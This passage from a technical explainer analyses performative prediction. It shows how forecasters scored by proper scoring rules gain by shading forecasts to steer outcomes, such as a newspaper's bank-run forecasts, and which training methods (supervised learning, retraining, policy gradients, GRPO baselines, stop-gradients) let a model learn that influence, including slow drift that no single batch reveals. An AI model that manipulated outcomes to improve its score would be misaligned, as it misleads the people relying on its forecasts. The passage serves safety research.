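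One of those assumptions is *mixture dominance*. Roughly, it requires the expected loss to form a bowl or a straight line when we vary the forecast that people react to and hold the graded forecast fixed. A straight-line p(q) satisfies this. So do influences that only shift or stretch a distribution of outcomes, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. An S-curve generally doesn't, because its two halves bend in opposite directions.

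When mixture dominance fails, the loss can have several valleys. The original bank-run example has a slope above 0.5 at every forecast between about 13 and 94 percent, and its expected loss looks like this:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected loss | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | Bottom of the lower valley |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | Honest forecast |
| 52% | 50% | 0.250 | Top of the ridge |
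| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | Honest forecast |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | Honest forecast |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | Lowest loss of all |

The newspaper scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which nearly makes it so. But a newspaper that began at 30 percent and made only small improvements would move down toward 3 percent. To reach 100 percent, it would first have to pass through forecasts that score worse. So even when influence is gradual, a forecaster that improves in small steps can miss a much better score, depending on where it starts.

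### Would a logarithmic score help?

The other common scoring rule is the logarithmic score. As a loss, it is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is the yes-or-no version of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models. Its expected value has the derivative

(q − p(q)) / (q(1 − q)) + p′(q) × ln((1 − q)/q)

This again combines an accuracy term with an influence term that is zero at 50 percent. In the newspaper example with p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q, the best-scoring forecast is about 27.9 percent, compared with 27.5 under the Brier loss, so the distortion is in the same direction but a little smaller.

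The two rules differ more at the extremes. A forecast of zero has an infinite logarithmic loss if the event happens, so the forecaster can't gain by forecasting zero for something that might happen. With p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, the best logarithmic forecasts are about 16.5 and 83.5 percent instead of 0 and 100. The honest forecast of 50 percent still does worse than these. Its expected loss is 0.693, compared with 0.665 when the forecaster publishes 16.5 percent and the true chance is about 30 percent.

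For rare events, an error of a fraction of a percentage point can still be serious. Suppose the honest forecast is 1 percent and the slope is 0.1. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is 0 percent, although the event then happens 0.9 percent of the time. The forecast with the best expected logarithmic score is about 0.64 percent, when the true chance is about 0.96 percent. That is better than calling the event impossible, but it understates the risk by a third. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that the logarithmic score's errors stayed substantial even for honest forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent when measured in log odds, a scale on which the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is large.

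### Limits on the error

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove limits on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. Their main theorem covers events with any number of outcomes and again assumes that the forecaster knows its own influence. It applies to any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that the rule and the influence function are both smooth at the forecast in question and that the rule penalizes small errors there at a rate above zero.

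The theorem uses a function G, the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q and the forecast has no influence. For a yes-or-no event, the limit is

|p(q) − q| ≤ |p′(q)| × |G′(q)| / G″(q)

The ratio compares the forecaster's benefit from shifting the event, G′, with the penalty for misreporting it, G″. For the Brier loss the ratio is the distance between the forecast and 50 percent, so the error is at most b × |q − 0.5|, which can't exceed b/2. For the logarithmic score, the largest possible error is about 0.22b. (Oesterheld and colleagues state both limits as distances across the two outcomes' probabilities together, which makes their numbers larger by a factor of √2.)

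If the slope never exceeds some b below 1, a second theorem limits how far the best forecast can be from the self-consistent one. For the Brier loss, this distance is at most b / (2(1 − b)). With b = 0.1, the error is at most 5 points and the distance at most 5.6, while in the newspaper example they are 2.25 and 2.5. An earlier theorem by Perdomo and colleagues also limits the distance. For yes-or-no events under the Brier loss, its limit is b, or 10 points here.

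Errors can be as large as these limits allow. If p(q) = 0.05 + 0.1q, the best-scoring forecast is 0 percent and the true chance is then 5 percent, so the error is 5 points, the maximum for a slope of 0.1. In simulations with straight-line influence functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the largest error equaled the limit for slopes up to 0.5. The largest possible error peaks at 25 points at a slope of 0.5, then falls because a steeper p(q) follows the forecast more closely. At a slope of 0.6 it is 20 points, as in the example with two extreme forecasts.

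Weak influence therefore guarantees a fairly accurate forecast, but a forecaster with strong influence can be accurate too. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the true chance of an event rises with the forecast at a slope of 0.97 until the forecast reaches 80 percent, then stays flat. The only self-consistent forecast is 80 percent, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0 percent lowers the true chance to 2.4 percent and the expected loss to 0.024, so the forecaster makes a likely event unlikely while being off by only 2.4 percentage points.

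The smoothness assumption also excludes some all-or-nothing influence. In the health ministry example, vaccines cut the chance of an outbreak from 70 to 20 percent once the forecast reached 50 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 50 percent, which is wrong by 30 points, but the chance has no slope at the jump, so the theorem does not apply there. In a more extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below 50 percent and impossible otherwise, and the best-scoring forecast is again 50 percent.

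If a forecast above 50 percent instead raises the chance from 20 to 70 percent, the slope is zero at both accurate forecasts, and the theorem correctly implies that the best forecast has no error. But the expected loss is 0.16 for the accurate forecast of 20 percent and 0.21 for the accurate forecast of 70 percent. Choosing 20 over 70 lowers the expected loss by 0.05, a hundred times what the newspaper gained by shading its forecast when the slope was 0.1.

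### What it costs to remove the distortion

The specially built scoring rule for yes-or-no events limits the error by making the ratio G′/G″ small. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, with G proportional to e^(Kq). The ratio is then 1/K at every forecast, so the error can't exceed b/K. If b = 0.1, setting K = 10 keeps the error within 1 percentage point.

The drawback is that the same mistake lowers the score by very different amounts at different probabilities. With K = 10, a given small error lowers it about five times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Guaranteeing the same accuracy with b = 0.5 requires K = 50, which raises the ratio above 4,000. A system trained on such a rule might forecast much worse near one half, where mistakes barely affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with this kind of guarantee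 has the same weakness, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Chan found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a narrower model that includes audits.

The exponential rule also rewards some honest forecasts more than others. In the original bank example, it rewards an honest forecast near 90 percent more than one near 10 percent, because its scores rise with the probability of the event. A mirror-image rule would reward the lower forecast more. To choose between the rules, the designer would have to know in advance which outcome people want, and the forecaster would still have an incentive to steer the bank toward one outcome.

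With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to its strength, although the constant in the proof is only about 0.013. Errors were much larger in simulations with the Brier loss. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear influence functions over five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The average error, measured as a distance across all five probabilities, was 0.10.

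The influence in those simulated worlds wasn't weak, however. The average error and the average gap between the errors and their theoretical limit imply a typical influence strength of about 0.56. The error also correlated less with the strength of the influence (about 0.31) than with the honest forecast's distance from giving all five outcomes the same probability (about 0.41). As with yes-or-no events, the forecaster tended to distort its forecast more when one outcome was already more likely than the others.

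## Which training methods register the influence at all?

A forecaster can learn different things from two training methods that use the same Brier loss and the same live outcomes. Supervised learning follows only the accuracy term of the loss's derivative, and this term pulls the forecast toward the event's true chance. A policy gradient normally follows the influence term as well, but a common way of reducing its noise can cancel that term.

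For the newspaper with fairly calm readers, where p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q, a method that follows only the accuracy term ends at the self-consistent forecast of 30 percent. A method that follows both terms ends at the score-optimal forecast of 27.5 percent.

### Supervised learning treats the outcome as fixed

In supervised learning, a developer shows the system a question with a recorded answer and adjusts its parameters to move its output closer to that answer. Suppose the newspaper prints q, waits, and records y as 1 if there was a run and 0 if there wasn't. Training then calculates the rate at which the loss (q − y)² changes with q when y is held fixed, which is 2(q − y).

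Over many days, y averages p(q), so the average gradient is 2(q − p(q)), which is the accuracy term. The influence term is missing because a run that happened on Tuesday stays in the data even if a calmer forecast would have prevented it.

Supervised learning on live outcomes even corrects a forecaster that has begun to exploit its influence. If the newspaper lowers its forecast to 27.5 percent, runs happen 29.75 percent of the time, so training pushes the forecast back up, even though this worsens the score.

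Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes this using the term *stop-gradient*, an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a derivative, even if it depends on the parameters. Supervised learning behaves as if there were a stop-gradient in front of p(q), though nobody has to add one. The recorded outcome is only a number in a file, so the training software cannot trace how the forecast affected it.

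### Where retraining leads

Developers often retrain a model on fresh data after each release. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealized version *repeated risk minimization*: at each round, find the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. For a single forecast under the Brier loss, that means publishing the frequency of runs that followed the last forecast, so

next forecast = p(current forecast)

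If the calm newspaper starts at 50 percent, its next three forecasts are 32, 30.2 and 30.02 percent. The distance from 30 shrinks tenfold each time because the slope is 0.1. If retraining settles on a forecast, the next forecast equals the current one, so p(q) = q and the forecast is self-consistent.

Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining is certain to settle. The loss must be smooth and curve upward everywhere, and ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model, must be below γ/β, the ratio of the curvature and smoothness constants introduced earlier. Under the Brier loss that ratio is 1, so the slope of p(q) must be smaller than 1 in size. Getting from an initial distance d to within a distance δ of the stable forecast then takes at most about

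ln(d/δ) / (1 − εβ/γ)

rounds. For the newspaper to get from 50 percent to within a tenth of a point of 30, the formula allows six rounds, and three are enough.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on one forecast. In the health ministry example, a forecaster that kept retraining would publish 70, then 20, then 70 again. With p(q) = 1 − q, its forecasts would alternate between 30 and 70, as in the endless correction that Grunberg and Modigliani described.

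Smaller steps help in the second case. A forecaster that moves only halfway from 30 to 70 lands on 50, which is the right answer. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small gradient steps converge to a self-consistent forecast from nearby starting points whenever the slope there is below 1, however negative it is. Keeping old data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier releases as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. With p(q) = 1 − q, a forecaster that pools its last two rounds equally gets 50 percent from the data produced by forecasts of 30 and 70, and it settles there after a few smaller swings.

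Retraining can converge to a stable forecast while making the score worse. In the earlier example p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, the slope is below 1, so retraining converges to 50 percent, which has the worst expected loss of any forecast. Starting from 30 percent, the forecast moves to 38, then 42.8, and on toward 50. The gap between the forecast and the resulting probability shrinks from 8 points toward zero, while the expected loss rises from 0.242 toward 0.250. A developer who looked only at the average Brier score would conclude that retraining was damaging the forecaster, even though its forecasts were becoming better calibrated.

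If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the starting forecast determines which one retraining reaches. In the original bank example, there are three: 10, 60 and 90 percent. Retraining moves the forecast away from 60, so a newspaper that starts below 60 ends at 10, and one that starts above it ends at 90. Retraining is not biased toward either the more predictable outcome or the one with fewer bank runs.

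### Estimating the influence on purpose

A developer can also restore the missing influence term by using *performative gradient descent*, which Izzo, Ying and Zou introduced in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021). This method gets the accuracy term from the latest data, as supervised learning does, and estimates the influence term by comparing the data that followed different releases of the model.

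If runs follow 29 percent of the newspaper's forecasts of 20 percent and 31 percent of its forecasts of 40 percent, runs become 2 points more frequent when the forecast rises by 20 points. The estimated slope is 0.1, which gives an influence term of 0.04 at a forecast of 30 percent. Because of random variation, the newspaper would need about 4,200 forecasts at each level before the 2-point difference was as large as two standard errors.

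An example in the paper shows the advantage of performative gradient descent. A model chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is θ times an outcome z, whose average depends on θ. Suppose that average is θ + 0.5. The expected loss is then θ² + 0.5θ, which is lowest at θ = −0.25. Full retraining keeps swinging between −1 and 1, because for any fixed set of data the loss is a straight line in θ and is lowest at one end of the range. Small supervised steps settle at −0.5, twice as far from zero as the best choice. Performative gradient descent is designed to find −0.25.

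Besides collecting outcomes, a developer using this method has to assume a mathematical form for how the data vary. To avoid fitting noise, Izzo and colleagues also require at least as many past releases as the model has parameters. That is easy for a forecaster with one adjustable number, but a language model with 14 billion parameters would need at least 14 billion releases, so nobody is likely to train one this way without a drastic simplification.

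*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to populations that take time to adapt. If depositors become nervous only after several weeks of worrying forecasts, comparing one week with the next would underestimate the newspaper's eventual influence.

Both papers treat the influence as something to use. The second describes the goal as a model that "induces a favorable data distribution" and also performs well on it. A distribution is "favorable" here if it makes the loss low. That can be a sensible goal if the loss measures something people want to reduce, but for a newspaper graded on accuracy, it means shading forecasts to make bank runs more predictable.

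### How a policy gradient includes the influence

A policy gradient needs no estimate of the slope and no assumption about how readers react. To see why, write π(q) for the probability that the policy draws the forecast q, and θ for one of the system's parameters. As before, L(q) is the expected loss when the newspaper publishes q, including the effect on depositors. The policy's average loss is

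J = sum over q of π(q) × L(q)

Changing θ changes how often the system draws each forecast. It doesn't change L(q), because depositors see the published forecast and not the parameters behind it. So

dJ/dθ = sum over q of (dπ(q)/dθ) × L(q)

Since the derivative of ln π(q) is the derivative of π(q) divided by π(q), this equals

dJ/dθ = sum over q of π(q) × (d ln π(q)/dθ) × L(q)

The last line is an average over forecasts drawn from the policy, so training can estimate it from experience. The newspaper draws a forecast, publishes it, waits for the outcome, and multiplies the observed loss (q − y)² by d ln π(q)/dθ. The training software can calculate that derivative exactly because π is the system's own distribution. This is the REINFORCE identity, which Izzo and colleagues credit to Williams (1992). They apply it to the distribution of outcomes, so they still have to estimate the slope.

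Suppose the calm newspaper draws 29 or 31 percent with equal probability. If the chance of a run were always 30 percent, both forecasts would have an expected loss of 0.2101, and training would on average favor neither. With the readers' reaction, the expected loss is 0.20968 for the 29 percent forecast and 0.21048 for the 31 percent forecast. Dividing the difference of 0.0008 by the gap of 0.02 between the forecasts gives 0.04, which is the influence term at 30 percent. A policy gradient would therefore push the average forecast down until it reached 27.5 percent.

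Treutlein and Hudson trace the difference between supervised learning and policy gradients to the order of differentiation and averaging. Supervised learning differentiates the loss for a recorded outcome and then averages over outcomes, while a policy gradient differentiates the average loss over the outcomes each forecast produces. When forecasts can't affect outcomes, the order makes no difference on average.

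When they can, the two methods may even move the forecast in opposite directions, given the same loss and the same readers. Suppose the newspaper in the original bank example starts at 55 percent and varies its forecasts only a little. The true chance is then about 53.8 percent, so supervised learning lowers the forecast, eventually to 10 percent, which calms readers. A policy gradient raises it, because the influence term at 55 percent is about five times as large as the accuracy term and has the opposite sign. The forecast continues to 100 percent and causes a panic.

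Other methods that compare the results of published forecasts behave similarly. *Q-learning* estimates the average score that each possible output earns, then picks the output with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson point out that these estimates would include each forecast's effect on the world, so Q-learning would pick the score-optimal forecast.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

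Most developers of forecasting systems use policy gradients, but they train on questions whose answers are already known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each market question, the model received news headlines from before a chosen date and output a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier loss.

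The model's answers couldn't change the outcomes, just as they couldn't with the records of old bank failures, so p(q) is constant and the influence term is zero at every forecast.

Old data can still reflect the influence of other people's forecasts. Polymarket's prices were public while the questions were open, and if a high price made some event more likely, the recorded outcomes include that effect. A model could learn from this data how people react to forecasts. But it couldn't earn any reward by using that knowledge to influence outcomes, because nobody saw its answers while the questions were open. Treutlein and Hudson similarly argue that a system trained on historical data may learn a good model of the world without learning to steer outcomes through its predictions.

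Later systems follow much the same recipe:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on past events with an offline collection of news, in which the model could retrieve only articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date.
- Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that fine-tuning raised the forecasting score of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 18.8 percent to everything scores 22.3.
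- Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that could consult Wikipedia revisions or news summaries.

*OpenForecaster*, a LessWrong post about the first of these systems, says the system uses old questions because waiting for future events would make the feedback too slow. Developers have therefore excluded the influence term mostly for convenience, and may stop doing so if live training becomes convenient enough.

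The choice of target matters too. The post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a switch from predicting Polymarket prices to predicting real outcomes. Prices had made training more stable because they are less random than outcomes. In live training with published forecasts, prices would probably also be easier to influence, because traders can react to a forecast within seconds, while most events can't be changed that quickly.

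#### Extreme forecasts without any influence

Turtel and colleagues also found that a trained forecaster can become too extreme even when it can't influence anything. They first trained the model with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each question (four here). It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. After this training, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. When they removed the division, 7.9 percent were.

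A question with a true chance of 30 percent shows why dividing by the standard deviation has this effect. If the sampled answers are all near 30, raising an answer by a point reduces the Brier loss in proportion to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 when the event happens, and increases it in proportion to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 when it doesn't. The event happens 30 percent of the time, so on average the two effects balance at 0.42 each. The division makes the update equally strong for both outcomes. The 70 percent of cases without the event then outweigh the 30 percent with it, and the forecast drifts toward zero. Overconfident forecasts are therefore not evidence of learned influence unless the developer has ruled out this kind of fault in the training method.

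### Several answers graded on one outcome

Training on live questions comes closer to making influence possible. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates 500 forecasting questions a day, each due to resolve the next day. A language model searches the web and gives four separate answers to each question. The next evening the system looks up what happened, grades all four answers against that one outcome, and updates the model with GRPO. Han and colleagues trained three models this way for eight days, and accuracy and calibration generally improved.

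The training loop stores the forecasts until the outcomes are known and never publishes them. Many of the questions also concern events that no forecast could change, such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas. But if a developer used the same design for the newspaper and printed one of the four answers, subtracting the group's average would nearly cancel the influence term.

The following derivation is original and doesn't come from the published literature. It assumes that

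- the system draws G answers independently from the same policy;
- the newspaper prints one of them without regard to its value, and readers react only to that one;
- p(q) is a straight line across the range of answers;
- the update subtracts the group's average loss but doesn't divide by the standard deviation;
- training moves the average answer up or down and leaves the spread unchanged, with answers falling symmetrically around the average.

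Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the loss of answer i is

(qᵢ − y)² = qᵢ² − 2qᵢy + y

Write q̄ for the group's average answer and M for its average squared answer. Subtracting the group's average loss leaves

(qᵢ² − M) − 2y(qᵢ − q̄)

The separate y at the end of the first line has disappeared. On a day without a run, that y lowers the loss of all the answers equally, so comparing the answers can't reveal the benefit of preventing the run.

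The outcome still appears in the second term, multiplied by each answer's distance from the group's average. Printing an answer above the policy's average raises the chance of a run by b times the answer's distance from that average. The product of the two distances is, on average, proportional to a squared distance, which is the same for answers equally far above and below. The second term therefore doesn't push the average forecast up or down.

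Suppose the group contains one answer of 29 percent and one of 31 percent. On the same outcome, the lower answer's loss minus the higher answer's is −0.012 + 0.04y. If the newspaper prints 29, the chance of a run is 29.9 percent, and the lower answer does better by 0.00004 on average. If it prints 31, the chance is 30.1 percent, and the lower answer does worse by the same amount. These differences cancel when the newspaper is equally likely to print either answer. When each answer had its own outcome, the lower one did better by 0.0008 on average.

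In general, the average push on the forecast is

one shared outcome: (G − 1)/G × accuracy term

a separate outcome for each answer: (G − 1)/G × (accuracy term + influence term)

With four answers and an honest forecast of 30 percent, the push is zero in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The factor (G − 1)/G appears because the average that the method subtracts from each answer includes that answer.

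Separate outcomes can arise naturally. A health service might send each of four similar patients a different sampled risk score, and each patient would respond to their own. A developer might run four copies of a simulated market and publish one answer in each. In either case, subtracting the group's average reduces noise without hiding the influence.

The influence term cancels only if the method subtracts the same group's average reward. If the developer grades four answers on one outcome and subtracts nothing, a quarter of the term remains, because one answer in four was published, and the newspaper ends at 29.4 percent. The same is true if the method subtracts a learned prediction of the reward that depends only on the question. Among the models that Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions, the best calibrated used ReMax, which they describe as subtracting a learned baseline.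 This choice doesn't affect influence on resolved questions, but in live training it could restore a signal that the group average would have removed.

Some influence remains even with the group average. If p(q) is curved, it leaves a remainder proportional to the curvature and to the variance of the answers. The influence also slightly affects the spread of the answers. With a slope of 0.1 and four answers, it weakens the usual penalty for varied answers by about 5 percent.

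A developer can remove the influence term by having the system draw two answers independently, printing one in the newspaper, and training only on the loss of the other. The graded answer has no effect on its own outcome, so the policy gradient follows only the accuracy term. Treutlein and Hudson suggest adapting a similar technique, *decoupled approval*, for cases where a score can't be differentiated directly, as with most language models that reason in sampled text before giving a number.

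For the newspaper with p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q, the methods compare as follows.

| Training method | Influence term | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning or retraining on live outcomes | Absent | 30% |
| Performative gradient descent | Estimated from earlier releases | 27.5% |
| Policy gradient, separate outcome for each answer | Present in full | 27.5% |
| Policy gradient, four answers on one outcome, no group average | One quarter | 29.4% |
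| Policy gradient, four answers on one outcome, group average subtracted | Cancels | 30% |
| Separate answers for publication and grading | Absent | 30% |
| Any of these on resolved questions | Zero | The frequency in the records |

### Is a stop-gradient enough?

The case for dropping the influence term began with an Alignment Forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022), which explains the incentive by comparing a forecaster to a trader. Suppose the trader can buy securities at gradually rising prices, and each security pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who can't affect the event should buy until the price reaches the event's probability. But if buying makes the event more likely, it also raises the value of the securities the trader already owns, so buying a few more at a small loss can be worthwhile. A proper scoring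 rule gives a forecaster the same kind of stake in the outcome.

One commenter asked whether a scoring rule could remove this stake by giving honest forecasters the same expected score at every probability, but suspected that such a rule would also remove the incentive to tell the truth. It would, because a rule is strictly proper only if the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probability, and a constant function isn't strictly convex. The commenter also suggested scoring forecasts in batches, which this argument doesn't rule out.

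In their later post, Treutlein and Hudson kept the scoring rule and changed what training optimizes. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient reports its real beliefs and has no incentive to choose one self-consistent forecast over another. They consider this safer than optimizing the score directly, but list several problems with it.

The developer may bring the influence back without noticing. Suppose a team trains ten versions of the newspaper's system with different settings, all by supervised learning, publishes their forecasts in ten similar cities, and keeps the version with the lowest average loss. Training used only the accuracy term, but the team selected on the full expected loss, so a version that happened to settle near 27.5 percent would on average beat one at 30. Treutlein and Hudson cite work by Krueger and colleagues (2020) on how this kind of outer search over trained versions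 can bypass a stop-gradient.

A self-consistent forecast can also be harmful. A forecast of a 90 percent chance of a bank run can be accurate and still be disastrous for the bank. If there is only one self-consistent forecast, developers can check in advance whether its consequences are acceptable. If there are several, which one the system reaches may depend on an arbitrary starting point. Treutlein and Hudson add that a system searching for a self-consistent forecast is still choosing between possible effects on the world, so they think the safest forecaster would predict only things it can't influence.

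The last problem concerns what a system learns, not what its training rewards. A forecaster trained on resolved questions has never been rewarded or penalized for influencing an outcome. If it learned to pursue good scores in general and could work out how readers would react, it might shade its forecasts once people began to act on them. Supervised training on live outcomes would push against this, because the shaded forecasts would turn out to be inaccurate. Training on old questions would not, because the situation never arises there. The derivative shows which behavior training reinforces, but not how a capable system would behave in a situation its training never included.

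Spreading the influence among many forecasters weakens each one's influence and doesn't require a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson analyze a market whose published probability is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, with each trader scored separately. A trader with 1 percent of the weight has 1 percent of the influence. If the calm newspaper published the average of 100 such forecasters, each trained by a policy gradient on its own score, they would settle at about 29.98 percent. But a trader with a large share of the weight would still have a strong incentive to distort its forecast, and could pull the published average away from a self-consistent forecast even if all the small traders were accurate.

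## Can a policy gradient climb a small influence without an exploratory leap?

On average, a policy gradient can learn to exploit a small influence if the published forecasts vary and the influence slope affects the score. No exploratory leap is needed, because forecasts a few points apart already lead to slightly different outcomes. However, the method needs many live outcomes. For the newspaper with fairly calm readers, where p(q) = 0.27 + 0.1q, the effect of the influence reaches one standard error of the noise only after about 8,400 published forecasts.

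### Small variations are enough

Suppose the newspaper's forecasts follow a bell curve with an average of 30 percent and a sampling spread (standard deviation) of 5 points. About 95 percent of them fall between 20 and 40 percent. The average loss is 0.212, and the gradient estimate from one forecast is

(loss − average loss) × (forecast − average forecast) / spread²

If the newspaper prints 35 percent and there is a run, the loss is 0.4225 and the estimate is +4.21, which pushes the average forecast down. If there is no run, the loss is 0.1225 and the estimate is −1.79, which pushes it up. A forecast of 35 percent leads to a run 30.5 percent of the time, so these estimates average +0.04. The estimates for a forecast of 25 percent also average +0.04. If runs happened 30 percent of the time whatever the newspaper printed, both averages would be zero.

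If the newspaper always printed exactly 30 percent, the signal would be zero. A lower forecast would still score better, but training would have no outcomes from lower forecasts to compare.

Training responds only to the part of the influence function that the samples cover. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that when a system called Laya adds bell-curve noise to its internal scores before grading, training follows, on average, the scoring function smoothed by that noise. Similarly, the newspaper's training follows the expected loss averaged over its usual forecasts. If the newspaper almost never prints a forecast of 80 percent, how readers would react to one has almost no effect on its training.

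The variation also has to reach the readers. *Narrow Decision Models* describes another method, in which the system picks an outcome at random according to its own forecast probabilities and earns 1 if the pick was right and 0 if it wasn't, minus the probability it gave that outcome. On average this follows half the Brier gradient. But if the newspaper trained its system this way and printed the probability instead of the pick, the printed number wouldn't vary, and training would miss the influence, as supervised learning does.

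Readers must also react to individual forecasts. If depositors respond to the average of the last 30 days' forecasts, each forecast has only a thirtieth of the effect on that day's outcome. If training grades a forecast on that day alone, the slope it can follow is about 0.003 instead of 0.1. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) derives a gradient for cases where people respond to a policy as a whole. It includes a separate term for their response, and an ordinary policy gradient omits that term.

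### Why it takes thousands of outcomes

A run raises the loss of a 30 percent forecast from 0.09 to 0.49. Since runs happen about 30 percent of the time, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √0.21 = 0.183. Dividing by the spread of 0.05 gives a gradient noise of about 3.7 per forecast, compared with a signal of 0.04. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so the signal equals one standard error when

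N = (3.67 / 0.04)² ≈ 8,400

This estimate is slightly optimistic because it treats every forecast as exactly 30 percent. Allowing for the variation between forecasts raises the noise to about 4.0 and N to about 9,900. One standard error is also weak evidence, and reaching two standard errors takes four times as many forecasts.

For other slopes and spreads, the same approximation gives

N ≈ p(1 − p) / (b² × spread²)

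The distance between the forecast and 50 percent affects the signal and the noise equally, so it cancels out. At exactly 50 percent, the influence term is zero and there is nothing to learn. In the table below, the self-consistent forecast is always 30 percent, so a slope of 0.01 means p(q) = 0.297 + 0.01q.

| Influence slope | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 2 points | Spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
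| 0.3 | 930 | 5,800 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 8,400 | 52,500 | 210,000 |
| 0.01 | 840,000 | 5.25 million | 21 million |

Dividing either the slope or the spread by ten multiplies the number of forecasts needed by a hundred. A newspaper whose answers mostly fall between 28 and 32 percent has a spread of about 1 point, so it would need about 210,000 forecasts even with a slope of 0.1.

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied the same ratio, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the square of the true gradient, in control problems such as steering a moving object toward a target. With bell-curve policies, they found that the ratio grows in proportion to 1/spread² when the spread is small compared with the variation in starting conditions. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for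 On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that the estimate's variance goes to infinity as the spread goes to zero.

A developer could remove most of the noise by grading several answers on one outcome and subtracting their average loss. But this would also cancel the influence term, so the forecaster can learn to influence the outcome only if the noise remains.

A newspaper that published one forecast about one bank each day would take 23 years to publish 8,400. The live training system that Han and colleagues built uses 500 questions a day, but over five observed days an average of 36 percent had no retrievable answer by the next evening, which left about 320. A system of that size that published one forecast per question would collect 8,400 outcomes in about 26 days, which would be enough if every question had a slope of 0.1. If every slope were 0.01, it would need 840,000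 outcomes, which would take about seven years to collect. Training repeatedly on the same outcomes wouldn't replace collecting new ones, because only new forecasts can provide more information about how readers react.

### Drift that no single batch can show

Suppose the newspaper's system updates after every 500 published forecasts. The influence signal in each batch is only about 0.22 standard errors, which is too small to detect from that batch alone. The batch's average gradient therefore points in the score-improving direction about 59 percent of the time.

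The forecast can still drift, because training updates the model without any test of whether the signal is real. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain that updates from very small batches are mostly noise, but that the noise averages out over many updates and the model moves in the right direction overall. Here, the changes caused by luck tend to cancel over time, while those caused by the readers' reactions accumulate.

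How fast this happens depends on the *learning rate*, the number that training multiplies each gradient estimate by before changing the forecast. Suppose the learning rate is 0.00001 per forecast and the spread stays at 5 points. A run after a forecast of 35 percent then lowers the average forecast by only 0.004 points. But the expected distance from the score-optimal forecast of 27.5 percent halves after about 43,000 forecasts, as given by

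forecasts needed to halve the distance = ln 2 / (1.6 × learning rate)

The 1.6 is the curvature of the expected loss, 2 − 4b.

| Published forecasts | Expected average forecast | Typical random deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0 |
| 43,000 | 28.8% | 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | 28.0% | 0.7 points |
| 200,000 | 27.6% | 0.8 points |

At 500 forecasts a day, the first 43,000 take 87 days.

A learning rate ten times higher than in the table would halve the distance in 4,300 forecasts. But the typical random deviation would grow to about 2.5 points, as large as the distance between the honest and score-optimal forecasts. The average across many systems trained this way would be close to 27.5 percent, but any one of them could easily end up above 30. With a learning rate ten times lower than in the table, the random deviation would be about a quarter of a point, but halving the distance would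 take 430,000 forecasts.

McCandlish and colleagues give a formula for the step size that improves the loss most in a single update. For batches of 500 forecasts at the starting point, that size is about 0.03 per batch, and a step more than twice as large would make the expected loss worse. The rate in the table amounts to 0.005 per batch, which is well within the useful range.

Gradual drift still requires evidence. By the time the forecast has moved halfway, the newspaper has published about as many forecasts as a statistician would need to detect the slope at two standard errors. No single batch would have been enough, but the statistician could detect the slope by comparing outcomes across the full log.

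The accuracy term would produce the same push of 0.04 if the forecast were 2 points too high. So when every answer has its own outcome, a policy gradient precise enough to correct 2-point errors is also precise enough to pick up this influence. If the newspaper started at 40 percent, training would lower the forecast mostly because it was too high, then carry it past 30 without stopping, and nothing in the training log would mark where correction ended and exploitation began.

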